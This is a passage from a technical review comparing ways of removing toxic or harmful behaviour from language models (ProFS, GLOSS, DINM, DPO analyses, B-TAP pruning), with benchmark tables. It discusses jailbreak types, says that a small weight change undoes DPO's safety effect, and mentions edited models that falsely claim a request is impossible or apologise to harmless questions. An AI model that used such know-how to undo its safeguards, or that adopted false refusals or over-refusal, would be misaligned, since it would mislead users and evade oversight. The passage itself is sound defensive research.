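The new vector has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. ProFS removes this component from every value vector in the matrix, so the block can no longer write along v. Suppressing individual toxic value vectors doesn't guarantee this, and it barely lowered toxicity in later experiments. But ProFS guarantees it only for the feed-forward blocks it edits. Attention blocks and earlier layers can still write along v, and Uppaal and colleagues leave attention to future work.

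The assumption that context cancels is only roughly true of the data. In one printed pair, both sentences start with the same words about a film, but one goes on to describe a series of interviews while the other insults the film. In another pair, about netball associations, neither sentence is toxic. As a result, some context remains in the directions. Multiplying a direction by the output embedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token, shows which tokens score highest. At layer 14 of GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters), the first two singular vectors gave swear words, but the third gave "disclaimer" and "Opinion" and the fourth gave "nation" and "globalization". ProFS keeps two directions on this model. It keeps ten on larger models, and some of those probably concern context rather than toxicity.

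Two of the paper's checks show how much the details matter. Both use RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the 1,199 provocative openings, and average a classifier's toxicity score over the completions. Both also measure perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Unedited GPT-2 medium scores 48.00% for toxicity and 29.70 for perplexity.

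- Editing layers 15 to 24 cut toxicity to 26.83%, with a perplexity of 32.50. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised toxicity to 74.63%, and editing all 24 layers left it at 49.80% with a perplexity of 46.25.
- Leaving out step 2 brought toxicity down to 9.91%, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the model wrote nonsense. As with DINM's repetitive answers, a toxicity score alone would have made the broken model look like the best one.

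### Few pairs and wrong labels

Uppaal and colleagues present ProFS as a cheap replacement for DPO. On GPT-2 medium, it needs far fewer examples:

| Pairs used | Toxicity after DPO (%) | Toxicity after ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| 5 | 47.85 | 40.68 |
| 50 | 47.38 | 30.64 |
| 100 | 46.12 | 28.62 |
| 500 | 37.61 | 26.83 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 | 26.62 |

With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. Perplexity rose by about three points after ProFS and hardly at all after DPO. The results with five pairs varied by several points between samples, so 50 is a safer minimum. Uppaal and colleagues explain the gap by interpreting ProFS as a single DPO step with the noise removed. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the gap, because DPO did not improve between 500 and 1,000 pairs and still scored 36.36% with 2,000.

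ProFS also tolerates wrong labels well. When the experimenters swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of 500 pairs, toxicity after ProFS was 28.15%, against 26.83% with correct labels. DPO on the same data reached 51.40%, which is worse than no training. The swaps have little effect on ProFS because swapping a pair turns its row in T from t into −t, and singular value decomposition depends only on squared lengths, so a row with a component of 3 or −3 along some direction contributes 9 either way.

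The ProFS edit therefore does not depend on which sentence in a pair is toxic, so swapping every label would give the same edit. ProFS removes the main differences between two sets of sentences, and if the sets also differed in length or style, it would remove those differences too. It is also robust only to swapped pairs. A pair in which neither sentence is toxic, like the netball one, adds noise in either order.

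GPT-2 medium also turns out to be a favourable case. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, retested ProFS using the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released:

| | Toxicity before (%) | Toxicity after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 54.25 | 24.49 | 30.01 | 33.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 | 34.78 | 7.71 | 8.94 |
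| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 | 28.73 | 8.96 | 10.52 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 | 42.33 | 13.35 | 16.01 |

Singh and colleagues also found that ProFS reduces toxicity, by 55% on GPT-2 medium but by only 17% to 31% on the three larger models. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks changed by less than a percentage point on all four. When they removed further directions from the final hidden state while the model was running, toxicity fell again on the three larger models, to 33.99% on GPT-J, so ProFS leaves a good deal of toxicity behind. In Uppaal and colleagues' own comparison on GPT-2 medium, an older method, DExperts, reduced toxicity much further than ProFS, to 13.87%. DExperts uses additional models to adjust the next-token probabilities, and it produced less fluent text and generated it more slowly.

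### One subspace for all layers

ProFS extracts a new subspace at every layer it edits. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined these subspaces in GPT-2 medium by listing the top tokens for the leading direction at each layer. In the middle layers, the tokens were swear words. In the first two layers they were unrelated words such as "Painter" and "court", and in the last layer they were single letters and common words. Projecting out the leading direction in the first two layers or the last would therefore apparently remove something other than toxicity.

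Their explanation is that layers differ in how strongly they represent toxicity. In the factor model, this means multiplying the toxic part Bf by a strength s that depends on the layer. Where s is close to zero, subtraction leaves mostly noise, and singular value decomposition returns the main directions of that noise.

Their remedy is to find toxic directions in the layers that represent them clearly and remove those directions from every layer. This makes sense only if a toxic direction means the same thing in different layers, and they offer two pieces of evidence that it does. First, the five directions with the most offensive top tokens came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21 and were nearly parallel. Each layer's direction was calculated separately, so this is good evidence for the middle and later layers. Second, they averaged the hidden states of 1,000 harmless sentences at each layer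 and added 100 times the direction from layer 14. At both the first and the last layer, the top tokens changed from ordinary words to swear words.

The second test is much weaker than it looks. Reading off tokens is a matrix multiplication, so the scores for x + 100d are the scores for x plus 100 times the scores for d. If d gives swear words, then adding enough of it to any vector also gives swear words, regardless of how the layer uses that direction. A better test would add the direction at an early layer and examine what the model then writes.

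The method built on this idea is GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression). The same group published a revised version, with newer models, in January 2026. GLOSS works as follows:

1. Extract. At each layer, average the feed-forward output over each sentence, subtract within pairs, remove the mean and take the top singular vectors, much as ProFS does.
2. Rank. Read off the top tokens for every direction from every layer, and score the direction by the share of those tokens that appear on a list of offensive words.
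3. Combine. Keep the directions whose score is well above average, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces a set of vectors to the few directions that account for most of their variation.
4. Project. Remove the resulting subspace from the value matrices of all selected layers, using the same I − P for each.

On Qwen3-8B-base, the final subspace has 8 of 4,096 dimensions. GLOSS needs more pairs than the GPT-2 results for ProFS might suggest. With 50 pairs, it lowered this model's toxicity only from 0.452 to 0.428. With 500 pairs, toxicity fell to 0.253, and adding more pairs reduced it very little further.

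The layers still have to be chosen with care. On Mistral-7B, Duan and colleagues got a perplexity of 231.7 when they projected the toxic subspace out of the weights from layer 2 upwards, and 9.7 when they started at layer 3.

### What the benchmark shows

The 2026 tests compare GLOSS with training, ProFS and two prompt-only methods. Both projection methods used 500 pairs, while safety SFT and DPO used 2,000. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-base, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. PolygloToxicityPrompts, the second toxicity test, uses longer openings.

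| | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 |
| Safety SFT | 0.415 | 0.590 | 10.73 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 0.314 | 15.24 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 0.589 | 13.83 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0.343 | 0.510 | 10.62 |
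| Self-examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 |

GLOSS reduces toxicity by 44% on the first test and raises perplexity by about 7%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, at right angles to the toxic one, leaves toxicity unchanged, so the reduction comes from the particular directions that GLOSS selects.

The lead over DPO is harder to interpret because the group used default settings for DPO but tuned both projection methods for each model. On Llama3.1-8B, DPO did better than ProFS (0.275 against 0.296, where lower is better), and GLOSS scored 0.245.

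The comparison with ProFS has a different problem, which is that GLOSS also edited more layers on four of the six models, including this one. On the two models where both methods edited the same layers, the gain was smaller: from 0.296 to 0.245 on Llama3.1-8B, and from 0.231 to 0.228 on Gemma2-9B.

Sharing one subspace is also probably not what makes GLOSS better. Without the ranking step, GLOSS still pools directions from all layers, yet this version scored worse than ProFS on RealToxicityPrompts for four of the six models. Most of the improvement seems to come from the word list. The group's ablations don't include the natural comparison, a version of ProFS that filters each layer's directions with the same list.

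Self-examination slightly beat GLOSS on the first test without changing any weights. The model judges its own completion, tries again up to three times if it finds the text toxic, and declines to answer if every retry is also toxic. GLOSS did better on the other five models, though only by 0.003 on Llama3.1-8B. A developer who controls how the model runs could therefore get a similar reduction in toxicity from self-examination and keep the original perplexity, but every answer would take extra computation. The main practical advantage of GLOSS is that it needs no extra computation once the edit is done, and a person who downloads the edited weights cannot switch it off by leaving out a prompt.

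### What a list of offensive words leaves out

In one of the group's own examples, GLOSS keeps the insult but makes the language politer. The prompt tells someone to get their head out of a part of the body, but stops before naming it. The unedited Qwen3-14B-base supplies the vulgar word and scores 0.855 for toxicity. After GLOSS, the model writes "your posterior and get to work!" and scores 0.011.

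This is to be expected, because the ranking step keeps a direction only if its top tokens are on the list. Suppose a direction helped a model explain how to sell a stolen painting. Its top tokens might be "buyer", "auction" and "dealer". None of these is offensive, so GLOSS would discard the direction along with the noise. The sentence pairs would be unlikely to reveal such a direction anyway, because their toxic halves contain abuse rather than advice. The toxicity tests would also miss the omission, because the classifier sees only the first ten tokens of each completion, too few for useful instructions. The group also ran two automated jailbreak methods against the edited Qwen3 models and reported low toxicity, but these tests used the same openings and classifier.

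Even within toxicity, a word list can be too narrow. Singh and colleagues argue that toxic meaning often emerges only from a whole passage, as when harmless words together form a threat. A word list can also be too broad. On GPT-J, the second direction that GLOSS found has "males" and "Females" among its top tokens, next to sexual terms, so removing it could affect medical or educational text, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles might not reveal this effect. In one mildly reassuring example from ProFS, which uses no word list, Mistral-7B could still explain the history of a swear word after the edit.

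The ranking also has a subtler bias. It treats a direction as noise if its top tokens make no sense, but the output embedding matrix is suited to the final hidden state, and early layers may represent the same information in a form that the matrix cannot decode. Lu and colleagues' classifiers, which take the hidden state directly as input, recognised harmful prompts only slightly less well outside the middle layers, so layers whose top tokens make no sense may still contain relevant information.

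Because ProFS needs no word list, it can in principle work on any kind of contrast. Uppaal and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B with 500 pairs of preferred and rejected assistant answers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the edited model's answers beat the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. With a second dataset, which divides harm into 19 categories, the edited model's win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity.

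These figures are weak evidence about harmful requests because the judge rated helpfulness and level of detail together with harmlessness, so an answer could win without being safer. The printed examples are not convincing either. When someone asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission, the original model gave a warning and then began a list of steps. The edited model replied "You can't" and repeated the question as a statement. This reply withholds the steps, but it makes a false claim instead of refusing. Asked about setting up a fake banking site, the edited model said it was impossible, then said the person could try, would probably succeed, and would probably get caught. Uppaal and colleagues take these answers as a sign that the model recognises malicious intent. A count of harmful answers on a standard set of requests would be better evidence than two examples.

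In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) left parameter editing out of their safety tests on the grounds that it mainly targets toxic content. ProFS was their only example of parameter editing.

There is also evidence that the approach would not carry over easily. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and then removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and removing the safety directions worked no better than removing random ones. The hidden states of harmful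 and harmless prompts also overlapped.

Ponkshe and colleagues studied changes from fine-tuning rather than offensive language, so their result does not contradict the reductions that ProFS and GLOSS achieve. Both findings make sense if toxicity is unusually easy to reduce. Swear words are a small group of tokens with similar uses, and removing one direction can make all of them less likely. By contrast, instructions for selling a stolen painting use much the same words as instructions for selling a painting one owns.

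## Does preference training leave the harmful parameters in place?

Researchers often justify editing weights by arguing that SFT and DPO leave the harmful parameters intact and only teach the model to avoid using them. An unusual prompt or later training could then bring the behaviour back, whereas an edit that removed those parameters should be harder to undo. The claim goes back to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which the papers on DINM, ProFS and GLOSS all cite.

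### How DPO avoids toxic value vectors

Lee and colleagues studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether text is toxic, on about 500,000 labelled online comments. Its input was the last layer's hidden state averaged over all tokens, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe amounts to a direction in the space of hidden states, so they could compare it with the model's value vectors. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They took the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe as their toxic vectors. For the toxic vectors they list, the top tokens are mostly insults, swear words and sexual terms.

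These directions influence what the model writes. Subtracting the probe from the final hidden state during generation lowered toxicity on the 1,199 provocative openings from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting a single toxic value vector instead lowered it to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training. However, the training did change how strongly the model activated those vectors.

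A value vector's coefficient depends on the dot product of its key and the incoming hidden state. Suppose a toxic value vector has the key (1, 0) and the hidden state is (2, 1). The dot product is 2, which GPT-2's activation function turns into a coefficient of about 1.95. If training shifts the hidden state to (−0.5, 1), the coefficient drops to about −0.15. The block then writes almost nothing along the toxic value vector, although neither the key nor the value vector has changed.

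The shift comes from tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative coefficient. If all 4,096 value vectors in a layer move by −0.001 along a direction, and each has a coefficient of −0.1, the layer's output gains 0.41 along that direction. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the trained model, where most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic one had moved opposite to the shift.

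They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic regions and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. To test this, they made a small change to the trained model's weights. Toxicity returned to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. They suggested that a more robust method might eliminate the toxic regions, which is what the editing methods try to do.

### What a 2.72% reduction can explain

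Wang and colleagues used a similar probe to compare SFT, DPO and DINM on Mistral-7B. They measured the toxicity of DINM's region, the value matrix of layer 32, as the average cosine similarity between its vectors and the probe. They also measured how far the coefficients entering that matrix shifted on SafeEdit's 1,350 test prompts. SFT and DPO left the matrix almost as toxic as before but shifted the coefficients considerably. DINM lowered the toxicity by 2.72% and did not shift the coefficients. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT and DPO bypass the region while DINM partly erases it.

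The set-up partly explains this contrast. DINM trains only the matrix in question and freezes everything before it, so the coefficients for a given text cannot change. SFT trained all the model's weights, and DPO started from the SFT model, so some of their effect was bound to appear in the coefficients.

The 2.72% is hard to reconcile with an increase in safe responses from about 47% to 97%. The amount that the block writes along the probe's direction t is

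m₁(v₁·t) + m₂(v₂·t) + … + mₙ(vₙ·t)

If every product v·t shrinks by 2.72%, their sum also shrinks by 2.72%, and the other 31 layers write as much along t as before. A few important vectors might change by more than the average. But cosine similarities can be positive or negative, so their average may be close to zero, and then a percentage change in it means little.

I also doubt that the probe measures the right thing. Wang and colleagues trained it on rude online comments, but SafeEdit tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, which it can do politely. A second probe for something unrelated, such as whether a text is about sport, would be a useful control. Ten steps of training towards an apology probably change the matrix's similarity to many directions, so a drop of 2.72% may be ordinary.

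The simpler explanation is that DINM adds a strong tendency to refuse, which would also explain the apologies to harmless questions in later tests. Wang and colleagues call their own mechanism hypothetical. They also suggest that SFT and DPO generalise poorly because they leave toxic regions in place. But in their comparison on unseen prompts, DPO came within four points of DINM on Mistral, so there is little poor generalisation to explain.

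### Toxic neurons account for little of DPO's effect

If DPO works by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, reducing only those neurons' activation in the model before DPO should lower toxicity almost as much. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is also an author of this paper.

Their test is called activation patching (an "activation" is a neuron's coefficient). They ran the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 openings and recorded each neuron's average coefficient. Then they ran the original model, replacing only the coefficients of selected neurons with those averages. The resulting drop in toxicity, divided by the drop under DPO, gives the share of DPO's effect that the selected neurons account for.

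Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors are most similar to a toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity on GPT-2 medium, 16.5% on Mistral-7B, 3.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama, patching lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. The original explanation works best on GPT-2 medium, the one model that Lee and colleagues had studied, but even there it leaves about three-quarters of the reduction unexplained. DPO does not seem to single out toxic neurons, since the correlation between how toxic a neuron's value vector is and how much its coefficient changed was 0.004 or less on every model.

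Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes across the whole network. A neuron contributes m(v·t) to toxicity, so there are four ways to make its contribution smaller or more negative:

| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | Change under DPO | Share of these neurons, GPT-2 medium (%) | Share of these neurons, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9 | 25.4 |
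| towards toxicity | negative | becomes more negative | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2 | 24.6 |
| away from toxicity | negative | rises towards zero | 50.9 | 25.5 |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons in the top row. Yang and colleagues patched the groups cumulatively, with these toxicity scores:

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
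|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching towards/positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Adding away/negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Adding towards/negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

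Patching all four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does on GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less on the other two models. This is a limited explanation, because the groups together contain more than half of all feed-forward neurons and were selected using DPO's own results. A neuron belongs to a group only if DPO lowered its contribution to toxicity. DPO raised the contribution of the remaining neurons, a little under half, and patching only those raised GPT-2's toxicity to 0.853. Patching the four groups can easily do better than DPO because it leaves out every neuron whose change increased toxicity.

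The shares are rough estimates for other reasons too. On Mistral, patching the roughly 71,000 neurons in the towards/positive group lowered toxicity less than patching 256 neurons did, so the effects of individual neurons do not simply add up. Replacing coefficients with averages also erases differences between prompts. A control that used the original model's own averages would show how much this affects the results.

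Even the labels "towards" and "away" depend on using a single probe. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxic directions on GPT-2, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another.

Reducing toxicity does not require large changes to individual neurons. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues skipped DPO and changed the coefficients of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. This matched or beat DPO on all four models, though the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations. So the small size of DINM's 2.72% is not a decisive objection in itself. However, these 1% changes affected every layer, while DINM changes one matrix.

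Yang and colleagues correct the account of where DPO acts but agree that it leaves much of the model intact. The value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those from before training, and they describe harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked". Both groups suspect that the cause is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. If they are right, the change is shallow partly because training also has to keep the model fluent.

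### Deleting 500 toxic vectors

Duan and colleagues tried the most direct form of erasure on GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B. They set the coefficients of the 500 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe to zero. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Qwen3, whereas projecting two directions out of GPT-2's upper layers with ProFS lowered toxicity by about 0.21.

They attribute this to the remaining vectors, which can recombine to express toxicity. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0). The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so a ranking by similarity might miss both, but their sum, (1.2, 0), points exactly in the toxic direction. A negative coefficient can also make a seemingly harmless value vector favour swear words. When Duan and colleagues flipped coefficients so that every vector pushed away from the toxic direction, toxicity on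 Qwen3 fell almost to zero.

The experiment does not show that the model compensates for the deleted vectors, though Duan and colleagues suggest this by describing toxic content as "reconstructed". The other vectors may have been producing most of the toxicity all along, as the patching results would predict. Deletion may also be partly counterproductive on GPT-2. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 neurons closest to their probe had slightly negative coefficients on average, so these neurons were already pushing away from toxicity, and setting them to zero removes that push.

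Either way, the result undermines part of the original argument against DPO. Lee and colleagues inferred that a model can still write toxic text after DPO because its toxic value vectors are still there. If deleting 500 such vectors barely affects the behaviour, their presence is weak evidence that the ability remains. A small change to the weights restored the behaviour, which is stronger evidence.

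### ProFS as a DPO step with less noise

Uppaal and colleagues argue that editing and training are related mathematically, and that ProFS approximates the first step of DPO with the noise removed. They derive this for a much simplified model, in which one matrix W connects the hidden state h to the output:

p(y | h) = exp(e_y · Wh) / Z

Here e_y is the output embedding of token y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each training pair has a toxic token t that follows a text with hidden state h_t, and a harmless token s that follows a text with hidden state h_s.

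Before the first step, the model and its frozen reference copy are identical. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss are therefore zero, and every pair counts equally. The gradient of log p(y | h) with respect to W is e_y hᵀ plus a term that comes from Z. Uppaal and colleagues take the Z terms to cancel, which leaves

∇L = (β/2) × average of (e_t h_tᵀ − e_s h_sᵀ)

(They omit the factor ½, which affects only the size of the step.) The next move is to replace h_t and h_s with the factor model behind ProFS, in which aμ stands for frequent words, Bf for toxicity (in h_t only), Cg for context and u for noise. Each pair then contributes

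(a_t e_t − a_s e_s)μᵀ + e_t(Bf)ᵀ + (e_t − e_s)(Cg)ᵀ + (e_t u_tᵀ − e_s u_sᵀ)

DPO subtracts a small multiple of the average from W. The Bf term contains the information about toxicity. The other terms represent frequent words, context and noise, and DPO needs many pairs for the unwanted parts to average out. ProFS is "denoised" because it cancels the context and removes μ before looking for toxic directions.

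The derivation has gaps beyond its simplified model. The Z terms cancel exactly if the two tokens follow the same text, but then h_t equals h_s and there is no toxic difference between them to find. If the texts differ, the Z terms generally remain. Also, subtracting e_t(Bf)ᵀ changes how W responds to inputs along the toxic directions, whereas ProFS replaces W with (I − P)W, which changes what W can output. The edit that matches the subtraction would be W(I − P).

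DPO and ProFS also respond differently to swapping the toxic and harmless labels on every pair. The swap reverses the DPO gradient, so training makes the model more toxic, but the ProFS edit stays the same. So even if the two methods find similar directions, they use them differently.

Measurements support this weaker claim better than the derivation does. Uppaal and colleagues computed the actual first-step DPO gradient G for GPT-2's value matrices and measured how much of it lies in the ProFS subspace, using the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖. The subspace spans two of 1,024 dimensions, so a random matrix would score about 0.04. They report a substantially higher ratio, which was greater in later layers and grew as they increased the number of pairs from 8 to 128. So DPO begins partly by changing the value matrices' output along the toxic directions.

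### Is erasing different from bypassing?

After ProFS or GLOSS, an edited feed-forward block cannot write along the removed directions, whatever the prompt. DPO instead shifts hidden states, so a prompt that shifts them back can activate the toxic value vectors again.

For the model as a whole, DPO and ProFS differ in degree. DPO's bypass consists of changed weights, many of them in value matrices, and a model edited by projection can still express toxicity through its attention blocks and unedited layers. Despite its paper's description, DINM is closer to DPO than to ProFS, because no step of the procedure removes a harmful direction.

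Whether an ability is gone depends on how hard it is to bring back, and the similarity between old and new weights doesn't measure that. Lee and colleagues showed that a small weight change was enough to undo DPO on GPT-2 medium. The robustness tests of DINM and GLOSS used new prompts and jailbreaks, which do not change the weights. A fair comparison would apply the same amount of harmful fine-tuning to an edited model and a DPO-trained model, then measure how quickly each starts producing harmful responses again.

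## Pruning the weights that support harmful answers (B-TAP)

B-TAP identifies individual weights that make harmful answers more probable and sets them to zero, whereas the methods described so far retrain a matrix or project a direction out of it. It targets compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic language. Orgad and colleagues introduced it in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They ran some of their tests with the model's refusals disabled, so an edit that had only made the model refuse more often would do badly on those tests.

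B-TAP is presented as a way to study models, not as a finished defence. The reasoning is similar to how neurologists learn from brain injuries. If damage to one part of the brain removes one ability but spares another, the two abilities probably depend on different parts.

### How B-TAP chooses its weights

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) introduced the underlying score to shrink image classifiers before training them. The score estimates how much the loss would change if a given connection were removed. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every weight, or 8 billion runs for a model with 8 billion parameters, so SNIP estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each weight by its gradient. It ignores the sign because the score was used to choose which connections to keep, and a connection with a strong effect in either direction seemed worth training.

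Wei and colleagues used the same unsigned score in 2024 to choose weights to delete, with refusals as the behaviour of interest. B-TAP keeps the sign and considers only negative scores, which belong to weights that support the harmful answer. Three invented weights show how the selection works:

| Weight w | Gradient on harmful answer | Score I | Ranks high on ordinary answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
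| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 | no | set to zero |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.10 | no | kept |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | yes | kept |

Deleting the first weight would raise the loss by about 0.30, making the harmful answer about 26% less probable. Deleting the second would make the harmful answer more probable. The third supports the harmful answer but also matters for ordinary text, so B-TAP does not prune it.

B-TAP keeps the sign of each score when it averages a weight's scores over all harmful answers, so positive and negative scores cancel. A weight that scores −0.3 on one answer and +0.3 on another averages zero, whereas its unsigned scores would average 0.3. B-TAP is therefore more likely to prune weights that support many harmful answers than weights that support some and hinder others.

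The last step is the set difference that Wei and colleagues had used for refusals:

selected weights = (top q by harmful score) − (top p by ordinary score)

The ranking on ordinary answers uses absolute values because removing a weight that strongly influences ordinary text is risky whether the influence is positive or negative. Orgad and colleagues found that this mix of signed and unsigned scores best balanced reducing harmfulness with preserving utility.

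B-TAP deletes between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues had to delete a share thousands of times larger to remove refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, B-TAP selects the top 0.004% of weights by harmful score, about 320,000, then spares any that are also in the top 0.07% by ordinary score. This protection step probably rules out most of the candidates. If no more than 80,000 remain, at least three-quarters of the weights that matter most for harmful answers also matter for ordinary ones.

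#### Harmful answers against ordinary answers

B-TAP compares harmful answers with ordinary answers to other prompts, whereas DINM compares two responses to the same prompt and ProFS compares two continuations of the same opening. For example, B-TAP might compare an answer telling the thief where to sell the painting with a recipe. It has an advantage over DINM because it doesn't use refusals, so it cannot misidentify weights that produce apologies as weights that make the model safe.

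The drawback is that the two sets of answers differ in subject matter and authorship as well as harmfulness. The harmful requests are 412 items from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and the model wrote the answers while its refusals were disabled. The ordinary examples are 412 instructions with ready-made answers from Alpaca, a general training set, excluding its safety-related prompts. A weight that merely handles the vocabulary of crime could therefore be selected. Orgad and colleagues removed one source of such errors by scoring raw text without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They suspect that with the markers present, the score picks out weights that process the chat format.

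Computing gradients for a whole model also takes a lot of memory. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues) pursues the same goal with a score that needs no gradients and runs on modest hardware.

### Harmfulness under jailbreaks

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. For each model, Orgad and colleagues chose p and q using 100 further AdvBench requests, aiming for a StrongREJECT score below 0.1 with the smallest loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. Most of the tests used a different dataset of requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content.

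The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning. A dash means that the jailbreak did not work on the unpruned model.

| Jailbreak | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Automatically optimised text | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Encoded requests | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
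| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Most of these reductions are very large given how few weights were deleted. An exception is Llama on very long prompts, where pruning removed less than half of the harmfulness. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the unpruned one (0.245 against 0.218).

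The hardest test removes the refusal weights and adds a second jailbreak. Here pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B Qwen scored 0.13, but the pruned 32B Qwen still scored 0.46. Under the same combination, results on the AdvBench validation requests were much better, with reductions of 97% on Llama and 92% on the 32B Qwen. Part of the gap may be due to the settings, since the weaker results use those of the main experiments, while the validation results use the best settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by no more than ten points. But the validation requests also come from the same dataset as the pruning examples, so the weaker results are the better guide to how B-TAP handles unfamiliar requests.

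When the pruned models don't give a harmful answer, they often don't refuse either. Of four printed answers produced under this combination, two consist of one repeated letter and one is stuck in a loop. This resembles the repetition that Dong and colleagues found after DINM, but the damage is much more confined. Orgad and colleagues had another model rate the text's coherence from 0 to 1. The 14B Qwen's score fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on harmful requests, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on trivia questions. A low StrongREJECT score after pruning therefore doesn't mean that the model refused.

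Pruning reduced utility slightly. TriviaQA accuracy fell by four points on both Llama and the 14B Qwen, and average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tasks fell by five points on Llama and four on Qwen. Perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1 on Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 on Qwen. These losses are small compared with the drop in harmfulness, but large enough that a developer would notice them.

#### Two controls

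Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting any 40,000 weights would have the same effect. They deleted random weights, matching B-TAP's selection in the number per matrix and the distribution of sizes, and neither harmfulness nor utility changed. This result was expected, and the control is a weak test, because hardly any single weight in a model of this size matters much.

The second, tougher control keeps the top-ranked weights and deletes the same number from just below them in the ranking. This also lowered harmfulness, but less, and the gap grew with the strength of the jailbreak. On Llama, deleting either set left harmfulness at fairly similar levels, but deleting the lower-ranked weights damaged instruction following more. On the Qwen models, deleting the lower-ranked weights damaged instruction following less but also reduced harmfulness much less. So the score ranks weights sensibly,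 but it does not find a sharp boundary between the weights that support harmful answers and the rest.

### Do different harms depend on the same weights?

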